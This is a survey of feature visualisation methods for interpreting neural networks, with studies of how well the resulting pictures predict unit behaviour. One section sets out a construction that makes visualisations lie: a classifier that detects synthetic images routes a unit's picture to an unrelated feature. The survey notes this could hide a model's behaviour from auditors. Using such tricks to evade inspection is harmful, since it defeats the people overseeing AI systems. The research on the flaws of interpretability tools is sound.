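Activation maximisation looks for an image x that makes p(h = 1 | x) large, while clamping draws samples from p(x | h = 1). As functions of x, these differ by the factor p(x), which is how common the image is in general, so a common image can appear often among the samples without activating the unit especially strongly.

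Erhan and colleagues saw such a difference in the digit network. The average sample nearly always looked like a whole digit, or two digits superimposed, while activation maximisation produced something more like part of a digit. They suggested that the part may describe the unit more accurately, because a whole digit also reflects the other units that helped generate it.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

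Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network starts from one activation on one real image and traces it back to the pixels. It uses positions recorded during max pooling, a step in which a convolutional network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood contains 2, 7, 1 and 3, pooling passes on the 7, and the method records that it came from the second position.

After running the image through the network, one sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one of interest. To reach the layer below, one puts each value back in its recorded position, replaces negative values with zero, and applies the layer's filters in reverse (flipped horizontally and vertically). Repeating this for each layer gives a picture in pixels.

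Zeiler and Fergus did this for the top nine images of each channel, which is how they identified the grass. In their network, second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and third-layer channels to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects, such as keyboards. They also made these pictures at intervals during training and found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper layers needed 40 to 50.

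A projection need not be an input that strongly activates the unit. For the input (1, 0), the XOR network outputs 1. Projecting this output back through the second-layer weights gives (1, −2), setting the negative value to zero leaves (1, 0), and going back through the first-layer filters gives (1, 1). The input (0, 1) gives the same projection. The projection marks both pixels although only one was on in each input, and the network's output for (1, 1) is 0.

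In a network with pooling, the recorded positions make the projection follow the layout of the original image. This helps a viewer find the relevant part, but some of the projection's resemblance to a real object then comes from the image and not from the unit. Zeiler and Fergus therefore checked their pictures by sliding a grey square across the image. The channel's activation fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection.

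### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues' main proposal was to search for the best input directly. Write a(x) for the unit's summed input before its nonlinearity. The aim is to find

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ρ is the average length of the training examples. The search starts from an image of random pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. At each step one computes the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives the change in activation per unit change in each pixel, and then updates

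x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, followed by x ← ρx / ‖x‖.

The first update raises the activation and the second restores the length. The search ends when the activation stops rising. The method works for any network whose gradients one can compute, but it assumes that the peak it reaches is representative of the unit's behaviour.

In the XOR network, a search might start at (0.8, −0.6), where the output is 0.2 and the gradient is (1, 1). A step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.9, −0.5). Rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.87, −0.49), where the output is 0.39. Further steps approach (1, 0). A search from (−0.6, 0.8) approaches (0, 1) instead, so a single run finds only one of the two best inputs. If both pixels start out negative, the gradient is zero and the search never moves.

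When different starting points give different answers, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the answers, keeping the best one, or displaying them all. Averaging is risky because the average can produce a low output. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) when rescaled to length 1, and the output there is only 0.59.

This problem hardly arose in their experiments. They ran nine random starts per unit on networks trained on 28 × 28 digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks. When they fed each unit's best pattern back into the network, it mostly activated that unit and not the others.

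With 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer converged to a single pattern, and the samples from clamped units varied so much that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues suspected that both methods had worked only because digits and small patches are simple, though they hoped convolutional networks would make larger images manageable.

An image that maximises one unit's activation may also activate other units. According to Nguyen and colleagues, maximising a classifier's output for "hartebeest" also tends to activate its output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope. To find what distinguishes unit i from the others, one can instead maximise exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), which is large only when aᵢ exceeds the other activations in the layer.

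### Inverting a whole layer

A similar search can target every activation in a layer at once. Let Φ(x) be the layer's representation of an image x, and let x₀ be a photograph. One looks for an image that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x),

where R penalises images that look unnatural and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the layer has kept some detail of the photograph, a good match has to reproduce it. If the layer has discarded the detail, the first term doesn't constrain it. In the XOR network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so inverting the first layer could return either one. The layer has lost the information about which pixel was on.

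Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied inversion to convolutional networks. They found that several layers keep photographically accurate information about the image, with different degrees of invariance to changes in geometry and lighting.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) replaced the search with a second network, trained to reconstruct images from representations. It recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the classifier's final class probabilities. But such a network also learns what photographs usually look like, so a plausible detail in its reconstruction may not have come from the layer.

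Inversion shows what information a layer retains as a whole, but not which units represent it. To study single units, researchers kept trying to make activation maximisation work on full-sized photographs.

### Why the images looked like noise, and how blurring helps

Without further constraints, activation maximisation on a large image classifier produces images that people can't interpret. Nguyen and colleagues show one made for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but it looks like high-frequency noise.

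Yosinski and colleagues suggested a reason for the noise but did not test it. In networks like AlexNet, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, while the five highest-frequency ones averaged 5.4. For both kinds to influence a second-layer unit similarly, the weights from the high-frequency filters would have to be much larger. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so each step of the search would change fine patterns more than coarse ones.

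The usual remedy is to add an assumption about what images look like, known as an image prior. One can subtract a penalty and maximise a(x) − R(x), or adjust the image after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where r makes the image slightly more regular. Yosinski and colleagues combined four such adjustments. They shrank all pixel values by a small fraction, blurred the image, set the faintest pixels to zero, and did the same to the pixels that contributed least to the activation. To estimate a pixel's contribution, they multiplied its value by its gradient.

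They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that gave recognisable and complementary results. For the "gorilla" output, some settings produced smooth shapes and others fine texture or sparse outlines. The settings caused these differences in style, since the unit was the same each time.

Each adjustment can also hide part of what the unit responds to. Blurring removes fine texture, and clipping faint pixels leaves an empty background even if the background contributes a little. Other researchers shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes.

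Even with these priors, the image for "bell pepper" often contained several scattered pieces of pepper. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this could be because the network learned only the shiny green skin and not the shape of the whole pepper, or because changing pixels independently makes it easier to add another patch of skin than to draw one complete pepper.

### Generator networks

In 2016, Nguyen and several colleagues stopped changing pixels directly. As the 2019 survey describes, they trained a generator network G to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, using the representations that CaffeNet computes in one of its later layers. To visualise a unit, they searched for the list h that maximises

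a(G(h)) − R(h).

Each step changes h, and the generator turns this into a coordinated change across the image. The resulting images had natural colours and complete objects, and were far more realistic than earlier ones.

The search can find only images that the generator can draw. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. A generator trained on photographs may still draw a whole animal, because fur appears on animals in photographs, and a viewer would conclude that the unit detects animals. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) rejected learned priors in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because one can't separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

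The generator's images also lacked variety. For any one unit, they looked much like the nine real images that activated it most.

### Several images for one unit

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) argues that a single image can mislead even when the search works perfectly. Its example is a model of a complex cell, a neuron in V1 that responds to stripes of one orientation and width wherever the stripes begin. The model's response stayed above 80% of its maximum for every starting position, but one position produced a slightly stronger response than the rest. In four of six runs, activation maximisation returned an image with the stripes in that position. The image would look the same for a simple cell, which responds only to stripes in one position.

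This also weakens the test with nine random starts. If all nine lead to the same pattern, the unit may respond mainly to that pattern, or it may respond almost as strongly to many others.

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images x₁ to xₙ together, maximising

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards activation. In the second, P is the probability of the image under a separate model of natural images. The third rewards the distance d between the two most similar images in the batch, which spreads the images for the model cell evenly over all positions of the stripes. If it rewarded the average distance instead, a batch could score well with half its images at one position, half at the opposite position, and none in between.

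They applied this to VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of the VGG11 network discussed earlier, using the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. One unit in a middle layer responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position or direction. Another responded to a round shape in the lower half of its receptive field, in various sizes and colours. All 256 units in that layer allowed more variety than units in the same architecture with random weights, so training had produced the invariance. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50, trained on the same task, were much less invariant to the position of stripes.

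Cadena and colleagues measured the distance d in the activations of the preceding layer, to favour differences that affect the network's activations. In the XOR network, this distance would not separate (1, 0) from (0, 1), because their first-layer activations are identical. A distance in pixels would separate them, but in a larger network it would also reward trivial differences, such as faint noise.

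### Constraints on frequency and on activations

Noise became a worse problem with vision transformers. Fel and colleagues examined an earlier method, by Olah and colleagues, that describes the image as a sum of waves and gives more weight to low frequencies. It had worked for VGG, but for a vision transformer it produced images with far more high-frequency content than real photographs have.

Their own method, MACO, fixes the frequency content in advance. It sets the strength r of each wave to its average over the ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases φ, or where each wave begins:

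x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ is the operation that adds the waves together to form an image. The reasoning is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. At each step MACO also crops the image at random and adds noise.

Fel and colleagues tested images made for a vision transformer's output classes on six other classifiers. The classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of MACO's images and 25% to 62% of the earlier method's.

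MACO gives every image the frequency content of an average photograph, so it can't show that a unit responds to an unnatural amount of fine texture. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image outside the natural range. The more natural images, made with random crops and noise, also activated their targets less. For one transformer, the target output reached about 5 with crops and noise, and 11.7 without them.

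In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust a new image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For each channel, they sort the activations of the new image and those of the references by size, then reduce the differences between the two sorted lists. This discourages images that repeat the same motif everywhere, because they have too many high activations to match the references.

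A large vision transformer assigned 99.8% of the images VITAL generated from it to the intended class, compared with 44.3% of MACO's. But VITAL starts with more information than MACO. For an output class, it uses photographs of that class as references. For a unit inside the network, it uses the real image patches that activate the unit most, so anything missing from those patches will probably be missing from the picture too.

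Reference images can also add things that the unit ignores. If most photographs of birds include grass, matching their activations would put grass into the picture for a unit that detects beaks. VITAL reduces this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Vision transformers

In a convolutional network, the obvious thing to visualise is a channel. Transformers have no single equivalent of a convolutional activation map, as *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out. The paper discusses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a decision. In a transformer, one could use the vectors for the image patches, the attention weights that determine how information moves between patches, or the residual stream. A picture of "layer 8" is therefore hard to interpret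 unless its maker states which of these it shows.

Once someone has made that choice, activation maximisation needs little change. Fel and colleagues used MACO on channels at several depths of a transformer, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a single procedure for the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and transformers.

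*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies learned directions in a transformer's representations instead of single units. In early layers, many of these directions were active in only a few patches of a real image, sometimes just one, so viewers could learn very little from the whole image. Showing the individual patches with the highest activations worked better.

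*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the search to latent diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation. The paper reports that the optimised images revealed structure that was not apparent from real examples or from steering (changing a feature's strength and watching the output).

### Text

For text, the easiest method is to run the model on a large collection of real examples and display the passages that activate the unit most, with each token (a word or word fragment) coloured by its activation. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for the part of an image generator that processes written prompts. One feature in an early layer was active on the phrase "crochet teddy bear". Another was active on prompts about Irish flags, Mexico and Santa, apparently because all three suggest green, red and white. That connection is a guess, which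 the examples alone can't confirm.

Activation maximisation is harder for text than for images because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) avoids the problem by optimising the vector that BERT, an early transformer language model, receives in place of a word. This vector can change gradually, but the vector that activates a unit most need not correspond to any actual word.

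*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) stays closer to real words by using the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to choosing one word from the vocabulary, which lets gradients guide the choice. The resulting short phrases activated the target units more strongly than the best phrases found by searching a corpus.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) searches for whole prompts that both activate a unit strongly and are probable under the language model. Like an image prior, favouring probable text makes the result readable, so its readability is not evidence about the unit. For one neuron in an early layer, the optimised prompts produced higher activations than the top examples from 500 million tokens of real text, but the paper concluded that they gave only a little evidence about what the neuron does.

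Optimised text can still reveal that a unit responds to word orders that don't appear in a corpus. The 2018 paper points out that if a corpus contains only grammatical sentences, all of a unit's top examples will be grammatical, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the unit has learned syntax. A search that is free to put words in any order can find a scrambled phrase that activates the unit just as strongly.

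## Can pictures of later-layer features be trusted?

People make pictures of later units to understand how the units respond to ordinary inputs, so one way to test a picture is to see whether it helps someone predict a response they haven't seen. The tester shows a person some pictures of a unit and two new photographs, and asks which photograph activates the unit more. A person who learns nothing from the pictures will be right about half the time. Activation maximisation dates from 2009, but apparently nobody ran this test on units in the middle of a network until 2020.

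### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the test in a laboratory on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. They then chose between two photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

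In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with real ones. With no reference images, they were close to chance. They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with real images than with synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues had included the real images only as a simple baseline, so they were surprised that people did better with them.

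In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% of the time with real ones. When they saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, their accuracy fell to 64% and 73%. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't.

Real reference images may seem to have an unfair advantage here, since the questions were also about real images. Borowski and colleagues answer that these pictures are meant to explain how a network treats real images. That seems right for most uses, but supporters of synthetic images claim another advantage for them.

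### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

Real examples often leave it unclear which part of an image a unit responds to, as with the bird on the branch. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim using photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. They covered different parts of each photograph with a 90 × 90 pixel square and kept two copies, one where the square lowered the activation most and one where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

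Four groups of 50 people, recruited online, each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. The group that saw none was right 60% of the time, probably because people can guess that a unit responds to the main object. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63%. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images and about the same with real photographs. It was no higher with a mixture of five real and four synthetic images, or with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

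Carelessness among participants doesn't explain the result, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. The square may partly explain it, since its fixed size and shape could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered. Even so, the experiment provided no evidence that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do.

### Harder questions and newer models

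Scores in the 2020 experiments were high because the questions were easy. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made the questions harder for two networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on a much larger collection of captioned images. They kept the same reference images but took the two test photographs from slightly less extreme parts of each unit's range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

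This is a serious limitation, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the test had become unfair because the reference images showed one kind of response and the test photographs another. They found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which they took as evidence against this possibility. But two quite different features can produce overlapping activations, so the finding doesn't rule it out.

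The main purpose of the 2023 study was to compare models. More than 1,900 people, recruited online, answered questions about 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to about 85%. With real reference images and easy questions, participants scored around 80% on all of them. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet.

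With synthetic images, people's predictions tended to get worse as the networks' classification accuracy rose. Researchers had developed the method for making these images mainly on GoogLeNet, which may explain some of the decline, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network. With real images, they found no relationship between people's predictions and the networks' accuracy. So readable pictures of later units are no better a sign of an accurate network than Gabor-like filters in the first layer.

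Synthetic images were much more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples (images with small changes designed to fool a network) than for the ordinary ResNet-50. Real photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images for both networks.

### Tests of newer pictures

Newer methods may produce more useful pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covered-square test for MACO, the method that fixes an image's frequency content in advance. The test had 174 participants and covered three networks, including a vision transformer. The type of picture significantly affected the odds of a correct choice. But the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named class. A picture can help with such a unit by making the class recognisable, so the result is little evidence about units in the middle of the network.

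Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches a new image's activations to those of real reference images, in a study with 58 people. Participants judged how well a picture matched a given word and how well a picture of an inner unit matched real images that activate it. They also described pictures in their own words. On these descriptions, VITAL's median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than competing methods' scores.

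The comparison with real images favours VITAL because its pictures are based on such images. People also did not have to predict an activation in any of the three tasks. The results show that VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but a recognisable picture can still misrepresent what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses a more demanding task on six vision models. Instead of single units, it tests directions in a layer's representation that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Participants see a synthetic picture of a feature, the images that activate it most, and heatmaps of where it is active in those images. Some then click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image, and others describe the feature. Clicking shows whether a person has picked out the right part of the image, which a choice between two whole images can't show.

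### A network with false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose pictures have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs. Suppose that unit F in the last layer of InceptionV1 responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by activation maximisation, and three further units:

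B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C,

where k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. With D = 3, F = 5 and k = 100, a photograph (E = 1) gives B = 0 and C = 5, so A has the same activation as the feather unit. A synthetic image (E = 0) gives B = 3 and C = 0, so A has the same activation as the donut unit. A search for A's best input therefore produces a donut, although A responds to feathers in every real photograph.

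The trick works only if E recognises synthetic images at every stage of the search, from the initial noise onward. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on images from many stages, and it classified 99.49% of new examples correctly. They could then give every unit in the last layer another unit's picture, or replace D with a filter containing the Mona Lisa. Changing all the pictures in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

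Geirhos and colleagues also fooled the method without a classifier, in a middle layer of a ResNet-50. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does. They used this gap by adding units with biases so negative that photographs never activated them. During activation maximisation, the added units became active and steered the search, so the pictures for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical. The network's accuracy on photographs didn't change.

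A company could use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from an outside auditor. An auditor who knew about it could search for the added units, and the pictures of D and F would still be correct. Switching to real images wouldn't remove the danger, because later methods, cited by Geirhos and colleagues, can manipulate which photographs appear at the top of a unit's list.

### Do ordinary networks process synthetic images differently?

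Ordinary training doesn't deliberately build a fooling circuit, but synthetic images and photographs may still activate different units on the way to the same output. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an unmodified InceptionV1. They chose ten classes, made ten synthetic images for each class's output unit, and measured how closely the activations in each layer matched those for photographs. If r is the average rank correlation between two sets of activations, their score for a layer is

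(r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Here r_synthetic compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means a synthetic cat and a real cat produce activations as similar as those of two real cats. A score of 0 means the synthetic cat's activations are no closer to a real cat's than an airplane's are.

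The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The correlation compares activations position by position, and synthetic images often repeat a motif in unusual places, which would lower the correlation even if the same channels were active. The experiment also covered only one method, one network and units in the output layer.

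Geirhos and colleagues tested whether synthetic images activate a network differently from ImageNet photographs simply because they are unlike the training images. They used NINCO, a set of photographs of objects from outside the ImageNet classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same class produced much more similar activations than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. So being unlike the training images is not enough to explain the difference, unless synthetic images are far less like those images than NINCO's photographs are.

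A high score on this check wouldn't prove that a picture accurately shows what a unit detects, since a realistic picture of a cow on grass could score high even if the unit detects only grass.

### What the best input leaves open

Better optimisation can't solve the whole problem, because we can know where a function is largest and still know little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a proof, which assumes that every pixel value and every activation f(x) lies between 0 and 1 and that the search works perfectly. The user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, f_max and f_min, and must predict f for any other input.

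A user who guesses halfway between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if all the user knows is that f is a neural network. Knowing that f is piecewise linear or monotonic doesn't help either.

An image with a single pixel x is enough to show why. Consider two small ReLU networks:

f₁(x) = 2 max(0, x − 0.5)
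f₂(x) = 2x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5).

Both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so both can have the same picture. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction for that input must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. The user can't even tell whether the activation is closer to its highest or its lowest value. (Both functions have flat parts, so the best and worst inputs aren't unique, but a very slight slope on those parts would fix this.)

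Stronger assumptions help only a little. If f is convex, meaning it never curves downward, the guaranteed error might shrink from half the range to a quarter, but no further. A user who knows that f changes slowly enough from one input to the next can at least tell whether a new activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

The limit applies even to some linear functions. Suppose an image has two pixels, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1. If the length of the input were fixed instead, as it was for first-layer filters, the two functions would be highest at different inputs.

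These are worst-case results. Nearly every function shares its picture with another function that would mislead the user, but the proof doesn't establish how often training produces the misleading one. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, so pictures of real units are usually not that misleading, at least at the extremes of the units' range. The same reasoning applies to a list of top photographs, since two units can share their top ten and differ on everything else.

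Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search. People predicted a unit's responses better when the direction changed less, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But another measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had no clear relationship with people's accuracy.

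### Pictures that survive random weights

Some methods, such as deconvolutional networks, start from a real photograph and send a signal backward from a unit to the pixels. A simple check is to replace the trained weights with random ones and make the picture again. If the picture hardly changes, it can't show much of what the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues say that many methods of highlighting the important parts of an image fail simple checks, citing 2018 papers by Adebayo and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues.

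A picture can survive this change because the backward pass reuses information about the photograph. Guided backpropagation, a close relative of the deconvolutional network, sends the signal back only through units that were active for the photograph, and it drops negative signals. Let gₖ be the signal that arrives at first-layer unit k, and let wₖ be that unit's filter. If the biases are zero, the picture is

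Σₖ max(0, gₖ) wₖ, summed over units with wₖ · x > 0.

Every filter in this sum has a positive dot product with the photograph x, and none has a negative weight. The sum therefore also has a positive dot product with x, even if the filters are untrained. With many random filters, the parts that don't match the photograph tend to cancel.

In a two-pixel example, eight filters of length 1 point in directions 45 degrees apart, and every signal is 1. For the input (1, 0), the active filters are (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which add up to about (2.41, 0), a rescaled copy of the input. Similarly, the input (0, 1) gives about (0, 2.41). An ordinary gradient keeps negative signals, which subtracts their filters from the sum. If the signal for the second active filter were −1, the sum would be about (1, −1.41), which doesn't resemble (1, 0).

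In a convolutional network the same thing happens in each small patch, so outlines reappear in the right places. A deconvolutional network doesn't block the backward signal at inactive units, but its recorded pooling positions can have a similar effect. A sharp picture of a dog may therefore mainly show that the photograph contained a dog.

A clean pattern from activation maximisation doesn't prove that the network has learned something, even when the process starts from noise rather than a photograph. The random filters studied by Saxe and colleagues also responded most strongly to regular stripes, so the same pictures are worth making for an untrained network.

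### One neuron with several meanings

Lists of real examples have a different weakness, which is that the pattern they show can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences from each of several datasets that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

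Someone with only one of these datasets could easily have named the neuron after songs or dates. To see how common the problem was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons and for only 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found one for 82% of random directions in BERT's representation, so a clear pattern doesn't show that a neuron is special. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

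Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the patterns partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar representations, so those that lie furthest in any direction are often near each other and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in the same direction have different topics in different datasets. The annotators contributed to the illusion too, as some were much more likely than others to see patterns.

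Unusual sentences took up much of the lists. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing these sentences didn't make the illusion go away.

### Making better use of the pictures

The BERT study also used the whole range of activations and found evidence that some neurons have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often each common word appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance agreement would produce.

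For images, researchers can likewise show examples from several levels of activation, including weak ones. Borowski and colleagues found that adding images with very low activations tended to improve predictions, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions. Images with mid-range activations would also let viewers check their guesses against the cases where people did badly in the 2023 study.

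Another precaution is to choose units at random, because researchers can make a method look good by publishing only the units with the clearest pictures. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, participants did slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The 2023 study first chose a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units didn't dominate the sample.

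Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining synthetic images with other evidence, including real examples. Mixing synthetic and real images didn't improve people's predictions in the 2021 experiment, so the main benefit may be that viewers can tell something is missing when the two kinds of image disagree. Olah and colleagues had themselves written that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." The pictures are good for forming a guess about a unit, but one then has to test the guess on inputs that weren't used to make the pictures.

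Testing every guess with people would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that their test would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, a small network by current standards. They released their participants' answers so others could develop automatic measures and check them against human judgement.

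## How can a unit be scored with numbers instead of by eye?

A program can score every unit in a network, but someone first has to decide what a good unit does. Researchers have built scores for whether a unit keeps responding to the same thing when the image shifts or turns, whether its activations match something people have a word for, and whether a sentence in plain English can predict those activations.

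### An invariance score

In 2009, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score for invariance, the degree to which a unit keeps its response when the input changes in a given way. They treat each unit as a detector that either fires or stays silent. Unit i fires on input x when

sᵢhᵢ(x) > tᵢ,

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's activation and tᵢ is a threshold. The sign sᵢ is +1 or −1, because some units signal their feature with a low value instead of a high one. Let fᵢ(x) be 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't. The global firing rate is its average over random inputs,

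G(i) = E[fᵢ(x)].

For the local firing rate, one collects a set Z of inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible. For each input z in Z, one makes a set T(z) of transformed copies, such as all rotations of less than 15 degrees. The local rate is the share of these copies on which the unit fires, averaged over Z:

L(i) = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z in Z} (1/|T(z)|) Σ_{x in T(z)} fᵢ(x).

The invariance score is S(i) = L(i)/G(i).

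Dividing by G keeps a unit that always fires from scoring well, since it has L = 1 and G = 1, so it scores only 1. Goodfellow and colleagues set each threshold to make G equal 0.01, or as close to it as possible. With G at 0.01, a unit that fires on 30% of the transformed inputs scores 0.30/0.01 = 30, and no unit can score more than 1/0.01 = 100.

The AND, OR and XOR outputs described earlier show why G should be the same for every unit. Swapping the two pixels changes none of these outputs, so L = 1 for all three. If the four inputs are equally likely, AND fires on a quarter of them, XOR on half and OR on three quarters, which gives scores of 4, 2 and 1.33. The three units are equally invariant, and their scores differ only because they fire at different rates.

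### Results with stripes and videos

Goodfellow and colleagues tested units with computer-generated gratings, which they could shift or turn by exact amounts, and with video of natural scenes at 60 frames per second. In the video, the transformed copies of an image patch were the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later. Video let them test changes that are hard to generate artificially, such as the changing view of an object as the camera moves around it (3-D rotation). Across 378 autoencoders, the two kinds of test gave similar scores for shifts. The scores agreed less well for rotation within the image plane, possibly because the researchers turned the camera by hand, which added other movements.

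Those 378 autoencoders had one layer each and differed in how strongly training favoured sparse activations and small weights. The highest-scoring networks had learned Gabor-like edge detectors. The best scored 32.41, compared with 25.88 for a network trained without either constraint. Networks in which every unit had learned nearly the same function scored very low. These results give some support to the old preference for Gabor filters, but only as a sign of tolerance to small movements.

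To study depth, Goodfellow and colleagues trained 73 stacked autoencoders, picked the best one at each depth from one to three layers, and retrained each 100 times from different random weights. The average score rose with depth (p < 10⁻⁶⁰), but the increase was smaller than the gain from choosing the right sparsity and weight penalty in a single layer. Deeper networks lost a little invariance to shifts and gained more invariance to both kinds of rotation.

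Depth had a much larger effect in a convolutional deep belief network, which combines RBMs with convolution and pooling:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grating, shifted stripes (phase) | 68.7 | 95.3 |
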